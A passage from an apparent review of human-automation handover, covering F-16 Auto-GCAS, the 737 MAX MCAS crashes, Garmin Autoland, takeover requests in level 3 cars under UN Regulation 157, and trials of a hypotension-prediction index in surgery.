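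In a study from the same research programme, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues asked the pilots to graph their trust in the system against what they thought it could do. A diagonal line showed where trust would match capability. The eleven pilots who completed the graph tended to start well below the line and move close to it with experience, though they remained slightly sceptical. Most of the pilots were also comfortable with a system at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale, where the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. The researchers attributed the fighter pilots' willingness to accept so much automation authority to their long and positive experience with the system.

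However, test pilots are an unusual group, and these had helped to develop the system they were judging. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the answers in its favour. Several pilots also said that Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they didn't need it themselves. Some decision makers took the harsher view that good pilots don't crash and that these accidents weed out weak pilots. Supporters responded by promoting the system as a way to improve combat ability as well as safety.

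In a later online survey of 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots, trust was related to human factors, what pilots had learned about the system, and the situation. Only about 12% had experienced an activation, so most were judging a system that had never taken control from them. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the study's first year. These pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, and news of lives saved strengthened their trust. When something went wrong, they tended to blame the hardware. They also reported that activations did not harm reputations, which the researchers had not expected.

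### Chevrons and the temptation to fly lower

The F-16 can warn its pilot that a recovery is coming. Two chevrons appear at the sides of the head-up display, the transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight, and move towards each other as the margin shrinks. They meet when 1.5 seconds remain and the pull-up begins. The warning makes the machine's next action observable and gives a conscious pilot time to recover by hand first.

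The chevrons also show the pilot exactly how much room is left. A pilot in a dogfight could use them to fly lower than before, treating the automatic recovery as a safety net. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that Auto-GCAS would change the way they fly, and one pilot said he was now more comfortable flying low. Pilots who tested systems during development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested systems for operational use typically wanted the chevrons on.

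The worry persisted once the system was in service, because the interviews by Ho and colleagues also suggested that the chevrons could change how pilots fly. The danger is plausible, but no one has measured it, and interviews can't establish how much lower pilots fly or whether the extra risk cancels out any of the benefit. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment that would compare the altitudes of pilots with and without the chevrons. Promoting the system as a combat improvement probably did not help, because it encouraged the use that its designers wanted to prevent.

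### The record so far

Auto-GCAS entered service in late 2014. By 2021, a Lockheed Martin spokesperson credited it with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. The company's page now lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of the company's Israeli subsidiary gave the same figures as minimums when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s.

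The count leaves out unnecessary pull-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it can't show how often Auto-GCAS is right. The evidence for individual saves is much stronger, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has almost no other way to survive, and in the Nevada cases the Air Force compared the pilots' own actions with the time they had left.

Other forces are adopting the system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reports that the Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers. Taiwan asked the United States to speed up installation on its F-16s after an F-16V disappeared on a night mission in January 2026. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so the work involves new wiring, structural changes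 and a special computer. Auto-GCAS might not have saved the missing aircraft, because the pilot had reported a mission computer failure that left him unable to see his flight path or altitude.

### How MCAS worked

Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled when the nose was high. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack passed a limit, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot could stop MCAS and move the stabiliser back by pressing the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again.

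MCAS was reactive assistance with a great deal of authority. It compared one angle-of-attack reading with a limit. It did not predict where the aircraft was going, and it had no model of what the pilots were trying to do. The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any given flight, so a single faulty sensor could make the computer treat a normal climb as the approach to a stall.

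### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Mechanics had installed a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which was MCAS's only source of data, according to the summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator. The aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, but that crew's defect entry was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault.

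Neither the flight manual nor crew training covered MCAS, as Newser notes in its summary of the findings, so the pilots could not have looked up what was happening to them. According to the Associated Press's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), the investigators concluded that the aircraft crashed because nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction.

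According to FLYING Magazine, Boeing had left out specific training because it assumed that crews would recognise an MCAS fault as runaway trim, a familiar failure in which the stabiliser moves by itself. The standard procedure is to cut off electric power to the stabiliser with two switches. Classic runaway trim is continuous, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for several seconds, stopped when the pilot trimmed against it, and then started again, so each time the pilot seemed to have fixed the problem.

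Boeing had also followed guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that allowed it to assume pilots would respond within three seconds. Its safety assessment rated an MCAS fault as "major", two categories below "catastrophic", and that rating depended on a quick response. The Lion Air crew took longer than three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' finding that these assumptions were wrong. Boeing had not examined what would happen if MCAS repeatedly activated by mistake, as it did on the Lion Air flight.

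The second crash, on 10 March 2019, killed all 157 people on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. By then Boeing had told airlines about the fault and pointed pilots to the cut-off switches. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which they could not turn because the aircraft was flying too fast. They switched the power back on, which also reactivated MCAS, as AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience* describes. Telling pilots about the system was necessary but not enough, because the procedure relied on a control they could not use at that speed.

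### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both foreign investigations, examined these assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Besides triggering MCAS, a false angle-of-attack reading sets off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and makes the speed and altitude displays disagree. The crews had to find one fault among many alarms, much as the pilots of flight 447 did. According to Aerospace America, the NTSB found that neither crew immediately carried out the correct procedure in response to this combination of alerts. The board recommended testing each failure with every alert it would produce, which Boeing had not done for the aircraft's original certification.

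Boeing argued that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure, Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board*. Some evidence supports this. The Lion Air crew on the previous flight had the same faulty sensor and landed safely, and the Indonesian investigators also listed poor crew performance and maintenance among the causes, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*. The NTSB's report did not analyse the pilots' actions, as the board's chairman said. But a safety assessment has to hold for ordinary crews on a bad day. One crew coped with this failure and two others didn't, so it was a mistake to classify it as one that pilots would reliably handle.

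The Auto-GCAS team measured how quickly pilots respond in flights toward the ground. Boeing instead took its figure for pilot response time from guidance and did not check it against the full set of alarms.

### What the redesign changed

While the aircraft was grounded, Boeing revised the software so that MCAS takes input from both angle-of-attack sensors (Air101, 2019). The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. In the approved version, MCAS stays off if the two sensors disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can no longer move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract by pulling on the control column. The FAA also required pilots to train for the failure in a simulator.

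Nearly all of this is still reactive assistance. The engineers made MCAS safer by having it check its sensor data, limiting its authority and telling pilots that it exists. They did not give it any ability to predict events or model the crew.

### Information, precision and the return of control

Auto-GCAS combines the aircraft's position, speed and attitude with a terrain map and a model of the recovery, and its designers estimated the error in each. The original MCAS relied on one sensor reading and could not detect when it was false. This difference matters more because airliners rarely come close to a stall, so even an occasional sensor fault can cause most of the activations. The same problem occurs with alarms for low blood pressure, discussed in a later section.

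The two systems also differed in what the pilot could know. An F-16 pilot has trained with Auto-GCAS and may see the chevrons closing before it acts, and the manoeuvre is unmistakable. On the F-35, the system first prompts the pilot to act and takes over only if the pilot does not respond, according to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*. MCAS had no display of its own. The trim wheel beside the pilots' knees turned when the stabiliser moved, but it also turns during normal flight, and nothing indicated which system was moving the stabiliser or why.

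Auto-GCAS returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground, with the wings level and the nose up. Even a pilot who is just waking up then has some time before the next decision. MCAS also had a condition for stopping, but it depended on the faulty angle reading, which stayed high whatever the aircraft did. The system therefore kept activating, and each time it could leave the nose lower and the controls heavier. The pilots' only lasting remedy was to cut power to the electric trim, which they needed to recover.

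The comparison is somewhat unfair because Boeing meant MCAS as a small handling correction that pilots would hardly ever notice, not an emergency rescue. Auto-GCAS also had three decades of development and a small group of highly trained users. But MCAS's modest purpose probably contributed to the accidents, because it made the system seem too minor to explain to pilots, even though it could move one of the most powerful control surfaces on the aircraft.

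### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Auto-GCAS holds the controls for a few seconds, whereas Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for private aircraft and small business jets, can keep them until the aircraft has stopped on a runway. Autoland was first certified in May 2020 and is now installed in more than 2,500 aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). A passenger can start it by pressing a button if the pilot collapses, and it can also start by itself if it detects that the pilot has stopped interacting with the aircraft. The software then picks a suitable airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, radios air traffic control, and lands.

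Autoland's first real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air B200 out of Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers. As they climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. Both pilots put on oxygen masks and remained fully conscious. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that the emergency systems engaged automatically when the cabin altitude, a measure of how thin the cabin air is, passed a safe limit. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed there successfully.

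The pilots could have switched Autoland off. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reproduces a statement in which the operator's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said they chose to leave it on and monitor it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and didn't know why the pressure had failed. This is the operator's account of its own crew's decision, but the decision was sensible, because flying by hand would have added work when the pilots were least sure what else might go wrong.

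Autoland reacted to low cabin pressure. Thin air can make a pilot without oxygen unconscious within minutes, so low pressure is a reasonable sign that the crew may soon need help. It doesn't show whether they have put on their masks. Autoland nevertheless broadcast a message that included the words "pilot incapacitation", along with the runway and the expected landing time. Other pilots heard that the aircraft was in an emergency, and reports that the crew had collapsed spread online until the operator corrected them. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (ABC News, 2025) quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. Townsley said the crew had tried to communicate as far as the system's constraints allowed.

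*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that this was still the only recorded emergency activation as of October 2026. One landing shows that the system can work in bad weather over mountains, but gives little evidence of how reliably it would do so. It also can't establish how well such a system would work in an airliner whose pilot was incapacitated, which matters for the single-pilot proposals covered in a later section.

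Townsley called the emergency functions "binary (all-or-nothing)". The pilots could accept everything Autoland did or switch it off and fly the approach themselves. They could see what it was doing but could hardly direct it. A button to confirm that the crew were conscious would have let them correct the radio message and still leave the landing to Autoland.

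## Automated driving: asking a distracted driver to take over

Unlike Garmin's Autoland, most automated cars can't finish a journey by themselves, so the driver has to take over. How hard that is depends largely on what the driver was doing beforehand. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). The most important boundary for handovers is between levels 2 and 3.

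A level 2 car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in when something goes wrong, even if the car gives no warning. Some level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which makes them easy to mistake for level 3, but the United Nations rules on "driver control assistance systems" class them as partial automation. A level 3 car does the whole driving task under certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the driver may look away from the road until the car issues a takeover request. The manufacturer is liable while a level 3 system is active, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), but the driver remains responsible at level 2.

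### A fatal crash with a supervised system

In October 2025, a Changan Qiyuan A07 with its driver assistance on hit the back of a broken-down semi-trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, China. The crash killed a family of three. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that the car failed to detect the trailer and that the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. At 120 km/h, the usual limit on Chinese expressways, a car travels about 430 metres in that time. The official investigation found that the primary causes were the driver's over-reliance on the system and distracted driving.

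A car can't alert the driver to an obstacle it hasn't detected, so the driver was the only safeguard. But drivers easily come to trust a system too much when it handles nearly everything. Carmakers have also monitored drivers' attention poorly. Some systems only sensed small pulls on the steering wheel, and drivers got around them by hanging a weight on it. The investigators' finding is fair under the rules for level 2, but it was predictable that some drivers would behave this way.

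Warnings from assisted cars can also come too late to be useful. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that made them drift out of their lane. On average, the takeover request came 0.56 seconds before one car left the lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. Drivers in these cars would have to notice the problem themselves.

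### A takeover request, step by step

A level 3 car has to detect when it is reaching its limits. The main international rules are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves at up to 130 km/h. They may do so only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic.

A takeover begins when the car detects a situation it can't handle. The regulation distinguishes planned events, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. The car must request a takeover as soon as it detects an unplanned event. For a planned event, it must make the request early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver never responds.

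The car then alerts the driver with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel and switches off any film or game on its own screens. Within four seconds, the alert must become stronger and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat or a tug of the brakes. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving. It may slow down but is not normally allowed to stop. The autopilot of flight 447, by contrast, stopped flying the plane the moment its alarm sounded.

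Next the driver has to look up, put down whatever they are holding, and get their hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals. They also have to rebuild their awareness of how fast the traffic is moving, whether the next lane is free, and why the car has asked them to take over. No regulation can check this awareness directly, so Regulation 157 uses the driver's gaze as a substitute. If the driver simply takes hold of the wheel, the car gives up control only after confirming that they are looking at the road or the mirrors, or have turned their head towards the driving task. A driver can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel.

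The driver then has to deal with the problem and settle into steady driving, which can take much longer than the first movement of the wheel. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" at least ten seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It stops in its own lane, or on the hard shoulder if it can change lanes. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

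### Seven and ten seconds at 130 km/h

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds between the takeover request and the hazard, an interval researchers call the time budget. A car at 130 km/h travels about 253 metres in seven seconds and 361 metres in ten. If the driver has fallen asleep and the car holds its speed for the full ten seconds, braking at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres, so the car stops about 524 metres after issuing the request. For a planned exit, it would therefore have to issue the request more than half a kilometre in advance.

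At that speed, the regulation requires the car's sensors to have a range of only 150 metres, about four seconds of driving. The car can stop by itself within that distance, because braking at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres, but it cannot give the driver seven seconds' notice of a stationary lorry, let alone ten. A level 3 car with the minimum sensor range must therefore handle the lorry alone, and can give long notice only of things it has data on from another source, such as a map.

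In many experiments, the car hands over control because a crash blocks the road ahead, and the driver has to swerve around it. A car that meets Regulation 157 should brake for such an obstacle itself, so these experiments mostly show how people cope with urgency. They show less about the everyday handovers expected under the regulation.

### How long drivers take

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. They defined takeover time as the interval between the takeover request (or the hazard itself, if there was no request) and the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Across 520 groups and conditions, the average was 2.72 seconds. Averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second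 countdown.

The researchers also compared conditions within the same experiments, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer to take over when they were holding a device such as a phone. They responded about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. In a handful of studies, they responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a request that used sound or vibration than to a purely visual one. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers who were given more time took an average of 1.35 seconds longer, probably because they checked the mirrors or adjusted their seat first, so a long takeover time doesn't prove that the driver couldn't have responded faster.

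Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied handovers without an emergency. Their 26 drivers either monitored the car or read a newspaper, and resumed control at their own pace after a takeover request. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers took longer when reading, and their times varied more. At 130 km/h, a car following Regulation 157 could have stopped on the motorway about 19 seconds after the request, before the slowest of these drivers took over. The escalating alarm would probably have hurried them, but designers can't count on it. In The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, the researchers warn that lead times based on emergency experiments, such as the usual seven seconds, can be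 too short for routine handovers.

Real drivers may well be slower than both groups. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In simulators, participants expect to take over and often do so several times an hour, whereas the owner of a level 3 car might go weeks without a request. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), which tested different ways of presenting takeover requests, acknowledges that some of its participants could roughly predict when the next request would come.

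Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues found that the average takeover time and the spread around it rose together, with a correlation of 0.82, so anything that slows the typical driver also tends to produce some very slow ones. They say their analysis can't establish a safe time budget, because crashes may depend on extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

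### Why a fast reaction can be a bad takeover

A driver can grab the wheel in one second without knowing what is in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. The shortest takeover times often come from the most dangerous situations, so a low average may reflect danger. The pilot's first stick movements on Air France 447 were also quick and too large.

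*How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover* used eye-tracking in a simulator experiment to compare when drivers looked back at the road with when they pressed the takeover button. When the request interrupted a secondary task without earlier notice, between 17.9% and 25.6% of drivers pressed the button before looking up. These would have counted as quick takeovers if only the time to the button press had been measured, but for a short time neither the car nor the driver was watching the road.

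Other drivers look up in time but do too little. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some participants pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid the collision. A car that counts pressing the brake pedal as a completed takeover would have given them control even though they weren't handling the situation.

### Fitting the request to the driver and the traffic

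Instead of using a fixed interval, a car could estimate how much time this driver will need in this traffic. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports an experiment on what such an estimate should include. In a simulator, 57 drivers travelled at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway and were asked to take over nine times each, always seven seconds before they would have hit a crash ahead. The researchers varied the traffic (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and the difficulty of a memory task that occupied the driver until the request. Every driver experienced all nine combinations, and the researchers changed the order to limit the effect of practice.

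Denser traffic made all six measures worse. Drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer in time to a collision, and they felt less satisfied, more at risk and more pressed for time. A harder memory task affected only three of the six, bringing drivers closer to a collision and making them feel less satisfied and more at risk. It didn't significantly change how hard they braked or steered. Seven seconds' notice could therefore be enough on an empty road but too short on a busy one. The results also suggest that monitoring the driver with a camera isn't enough to determine how much notice to give, because traffic can matter more than what the driver was doing.

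Liang and colleagues propose giving drivers their predicted takeover time plus a buffer for carrying out the manoeuvre. They found that buffers of about five to six seconds gave the best results. An alert driver predicted to need two seconds would therefore get seven or eight, while a driver with a phone in heavy traffic, who might need five, would get ten or eleven.

The proposal is promising, but the experiment provides weaker evidence for the size of the buffer than for the effect of traffic. The time budget was always seven seconds, so drivers had a buffer of five or six seconds only if they took over within one or two, and drivers who react that quickly may be better at takeovers anyway. The researchers compared the adaptive budget with the time participants said they would have preferred, but nobody drove a car that adjusted its requests. Such a car would also need to detect that it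 was approaching its limits far enough ahead, and at 130 km/h it would travel almost 400 metres in eleven seconds.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, concludes that takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. Giving everyone a very long warning therefore doesn't solve the problem, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, making it a nuisance activation.

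### Monitoring the driver before asking

Regulation 157 already requires level 3 cars to monitor the driver. The car must have detected at least two signs in the previous 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of a control. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. It must also issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles or leaves the seat for more than a second.

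This monitoring is reactive because the car applies fixed limits to a few signals. It can detect that a driver has fallen asleep, but a driver absorbed in a film also blinks and moves their head, and would count as available. The rule also makes the car issue a takeover request exactly when the signals indicate that the driver can't take over. The request then serves mainly to wake the driver, and the automatic stop provides the real protection.

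Researchers want to estimate a driver's degree of readiness before the car needs help. *When Context Dominates* (2026) describes a simulator experiment that combined two hazards, a pedestrian and a crash, with three levels of secondary task, and recorded several kinds of signals from drivers as they took over. A car with a good estimate could ask a drowsy driver to take over earlier, or prevent automated driving from starting. Such a car would be anticipatory because it would predict what the driver will be able to do, although it would not infer what the driver intends.

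Early notice is a simpler form of anticipation and needs no model of the individual driver. The car can first ask the driver to watch the road, and later to take control. The first message, called a "monitoring request", gives the driver time to rebuild awareness while the car is still driving. In the eye-tracking experiment, it greatly reduced the share of drivers who took over before looking up, to less than 2.6%.

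*Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* compared gaps of three, five, seven and nine seconds between the two messages. Drivers took over faster with gaps of five or seven seconds than with three or nine, but the gap made no significant difference among drivers who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and worry. Early notice works only if the car can detect in advance that a handover might be needed, so it suits motorway exits and mapped roadworks better than sudden hazards such as a load falling from a lorry.

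### Shared steering

The car can hand over control gradually through shared steering, in which the car and the driver act on the wheel at the same time. A motor gently turns the wheel towards the car's planned path, and the driver feels the force and can follow or resist it. During a takeover, the car can reduce this force over a few seconds so that the driver gets used to steering again before doing it alone.

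Regulation 157 partly allows this. When level 3 driving ends, the car must not switch automatically to a lower level of assistance that keeps steering or controlling the speed, as such a switch could leave the driver unsure who is driving. But it may correct the driver's steering for a while and gradually withdraw that help. It may also weaken or block a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. For example, if a driver looks up, sees stationary traffic and swerves towards an occupied lane, the car could resist the swerve and keep braking.

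The first seconds after a handover are hard to design for because the driver's mental state is changing quickly. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) presents a computer model of how drivers behave in this period, based on steering and pedal movements recorded in a simulator built around the cockpit of a production BYD Han. A car with such a model could adjust its help to the driver instead of fading it out on a fixed schedule.

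However, if the car is handing over because it has lost the lane markings, its planned path may be wrong, and the force that shared steering applies to the wheel could push the driver in the wrong direction. Shared steering should help most when the car is still driving well, such as when approaching a planned exit.

### Level 3 cars at the end of 2026

Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold level 3 systems in production cars, and both have since dropped them from the models that introduced them. Mercedes-Benz sold Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022, at first for heavy traffic at up to 60 km/h and later at up to 95 km/h. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the company left it out of the renewed S-Class and EQS because of lukewarm demand and high production costs. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that in the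 United States the system worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight at up to 40 mph, and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware. BMW offered Personal Pilot L3 from 2024 to mid-2026, only in some versions of the 7 Series and only on approved German motorways at up to 60 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. Stellantis shelved its system in 2025 before selling it.

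S&P Global puts the price of the German systems at €6,000–7,000, though they worked mainly in traffic jams. Buyers had a reasonable alternative in BMW's level 2 assistant, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h as long as they keep watching the road. Level 3 also needs extra sensors and backup steering, brakes and power, because the car must be able to stop safely if a part fails and the driver doesn't respond. Regulation has slowed level 3 further, because each country must write Regulation 157 into its own law before anyone can use such a system on its roads. Only a few, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have done so.

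Reports differ on whether Mercedes will return to level 3. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* says the company plans to go straight to level 4, where the car needs no human supervision within its permitted conditions. Auto.cz reports that Mercedes is still developing a level 3 version for speeds of up to 130 km/h, but gives no launch date.

China is cautiously moving in the other direction. On 15 December 2025 its industry ministry approved two level 3 electric saloons for public roads, the Changan Deepal SL03 at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the Arcfox Alpha S at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Both must stay in a single lane on designated routes. People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* says the car issues a takeover request if the driver closes their eyes for long, leaves the seat or unfastens the belt. According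 to *Китай выдал первые условные разрешения на L3 автономное вождение*, designated operators run the cars, so this is a pilot programme and not yet ordinary sales to private buyers.

For now, most drivers of advanced cars will supervise a level 2 system. This avoids the takeover request but brings back Bainbridge's problem of a person watching a machine that rarely fails. China has responded with mandatory standards for level 2, which take effect in January 2027, and for levels 3 and 4, which follow in July.

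UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects them to enter into force in January 2027. The rules require manufacturers to show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and to keep monitoring its performance. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. However, it raises concerns about the unclear role of the "fallback user", who must take over when the system issues a request, and about the burden on that person.

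## Predicting low blood pressure during surgery

An anaesthetist stays in control throughout surgery, unlike the driver of a level 3 car, who gets the whole task back at once. Monitors track the patient's condition, and the anaesthetist decides on every dose. A machine that predicts problems can still change this work by prompting the anaesthetist to treat them before they occur.

Anaesthetic drugs lower blood pressure by relaxing the blood vessels, and bleeding or the surgeon's handling of organs can lower it further. Studies usually define low blood pressure, or hypotension, as a mean arterial pressure (the average over a whole heartbeat) below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for at least a minute. Patients who spend longer below that level have more kidney and heart damage after surgery and die more often, but it is unclear how much of this harm the low pressure itself causes.

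### From an alarm to a forecast

An ordinary blood pressure alarm is reactive assistance because it sounds only after the reading falls below a limit the anaesthetist has set, such as 65 mmHg. By then the patient may already need treatment. *Hypotension Prediction Index Software to Prevent Intraoperative Hypotension during Major Non-Cardiac Surgery* describes hypotension as a late sign that appears once the body can no longer compensate. In an editorial, Wijeysundera (2022) suggests that past electronic alerts may have failed to help patients because they came after hypotension had begun.

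The Hypotension Prediction Index, sold by the American company Edwards Lifesciences, is meant to warn of hypotension 5 to 15 minutes in advance. It analyses the arterial waveform, the curve that the pressure traces with each heartbeat, usually measured through a thin tube in an artery. Two patients with the same average pressure can have curves of different shapes, for example because one heart is contracting more weakly. The developers examined 3,022 features of the curve and more than 2.6 million combinations, and kept 23. The software multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a number from 0 to 100. A higher number means hypotension is more likely, and the usual alarm threshold is 85. The company keeps the features and weights secret.

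*Hypotension Prediction Index software for management of hypotension* reproduces the screen the anaesthetist sees. The example shows an index of 88 alongside the current pressure and pulse, the amount of blood the heart pumps, how much that amount varies from beat to beat, and an estimate of how strongly the heart contracts. These values help the anaesthetist find the cause. A large variation suggests that the patient needs fluid, while a weak contraction suggests a need for a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. If the vessels have relaxed too much, a vasopressor, which tightens them, may be the better choice. But the screen doesn't show which features raised the index to 88.

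The anaesthetist then has to decide whether to treat. If the pressure is about to fall because the surgeon is pressing on a large vein and will let go in ten seconds, a drug given at that moment could push the pressure too high.

In the terms used for the other cases, this is situation prediction. The index models the patient's circulation but not the clinician. It can't detect that the anaesthetist has noticed the trend and is already reaching for a syringe, so its alarm may be redundant. It provides information without being asked, and the anaesthetist keeps control throughout.

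### What the trials found

*Effect of a Machine Learning-Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension* (Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Amsterdam that randomly assigned 68 surgical patients to usual care or to the index combined with a treatment protocol. Both groups had the same blood pressure target of at least 65 mmHg. Among the 60 patients who completed the trial, the median time in hypotension was 8.0 minutes in the index group and 32.7 minutes in the usual-care group.

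The main measure also took account of how far the pressure fell. The researchers multiplied the depth below 65 mmHg by the minutes spent below it, then divided by the length of the operation in minutes. A patient who spent 20 minutes at 55 mmHg during a 200-minute operation would score 1 mmHg. The median score was 0.10 mmHg with the index and 0.44 mmHg without it.

Maheshwari and colleagues (2020) found no difference in a larger trial of 214 patients. Clinicians in the index group were supposed to intervene when the index passed 85. *Hypotension prediction index guided versus conventional goal directed therapy* notes that in a later analysis of the same trial, which counted only episodes in which clinicians acted after the alarm, index guidance was associated with less hypotension. The Dutch registration of a follow-up trial, Onderzoek met mensen's *Does HPI with diagnostic guidance affect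 severity of hypotension*, concludes that poor compliance most likely explains why the original trial found no difference.

That explanation is plausible, but the later analysis is weak evidence for it. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable only if the analysis includes everyone. Clinicians may have acted mostly on the alarms that were easiest to treat and ignored those that came during sudden bleeding. The episodes they acted on would then look better even if the index contributed nothing. If clinicians often ignore the alarm in a trial, where they know researchers are watching, they will probably ignore it in ordinary practice too.

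Most of the other trials measured blood pressure in small groups and favoured the index. Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes*, combined eight trials with 1,534 patients. In the seven that reported the duration of hypotension, index guidance shortened it by about 20 minutes on average (95% confidence interval 8 to 33 minutes). The researchers rated these pressure results at high risk of bias because the anaesthetists knew which patients had the index and could have watched those patients' pressure more closely.

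Patients care more about harm to their kidneys than about minutes below 65 mmHg. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial to measure such harm, with 917 patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. The manufacturer had no part in running the trial. In the index group, a reading above 80 triggered treatment with fluid or drugs. The other patients received their hospital's usual care, which for almost half of them included advanced monitoring of the heart's output.

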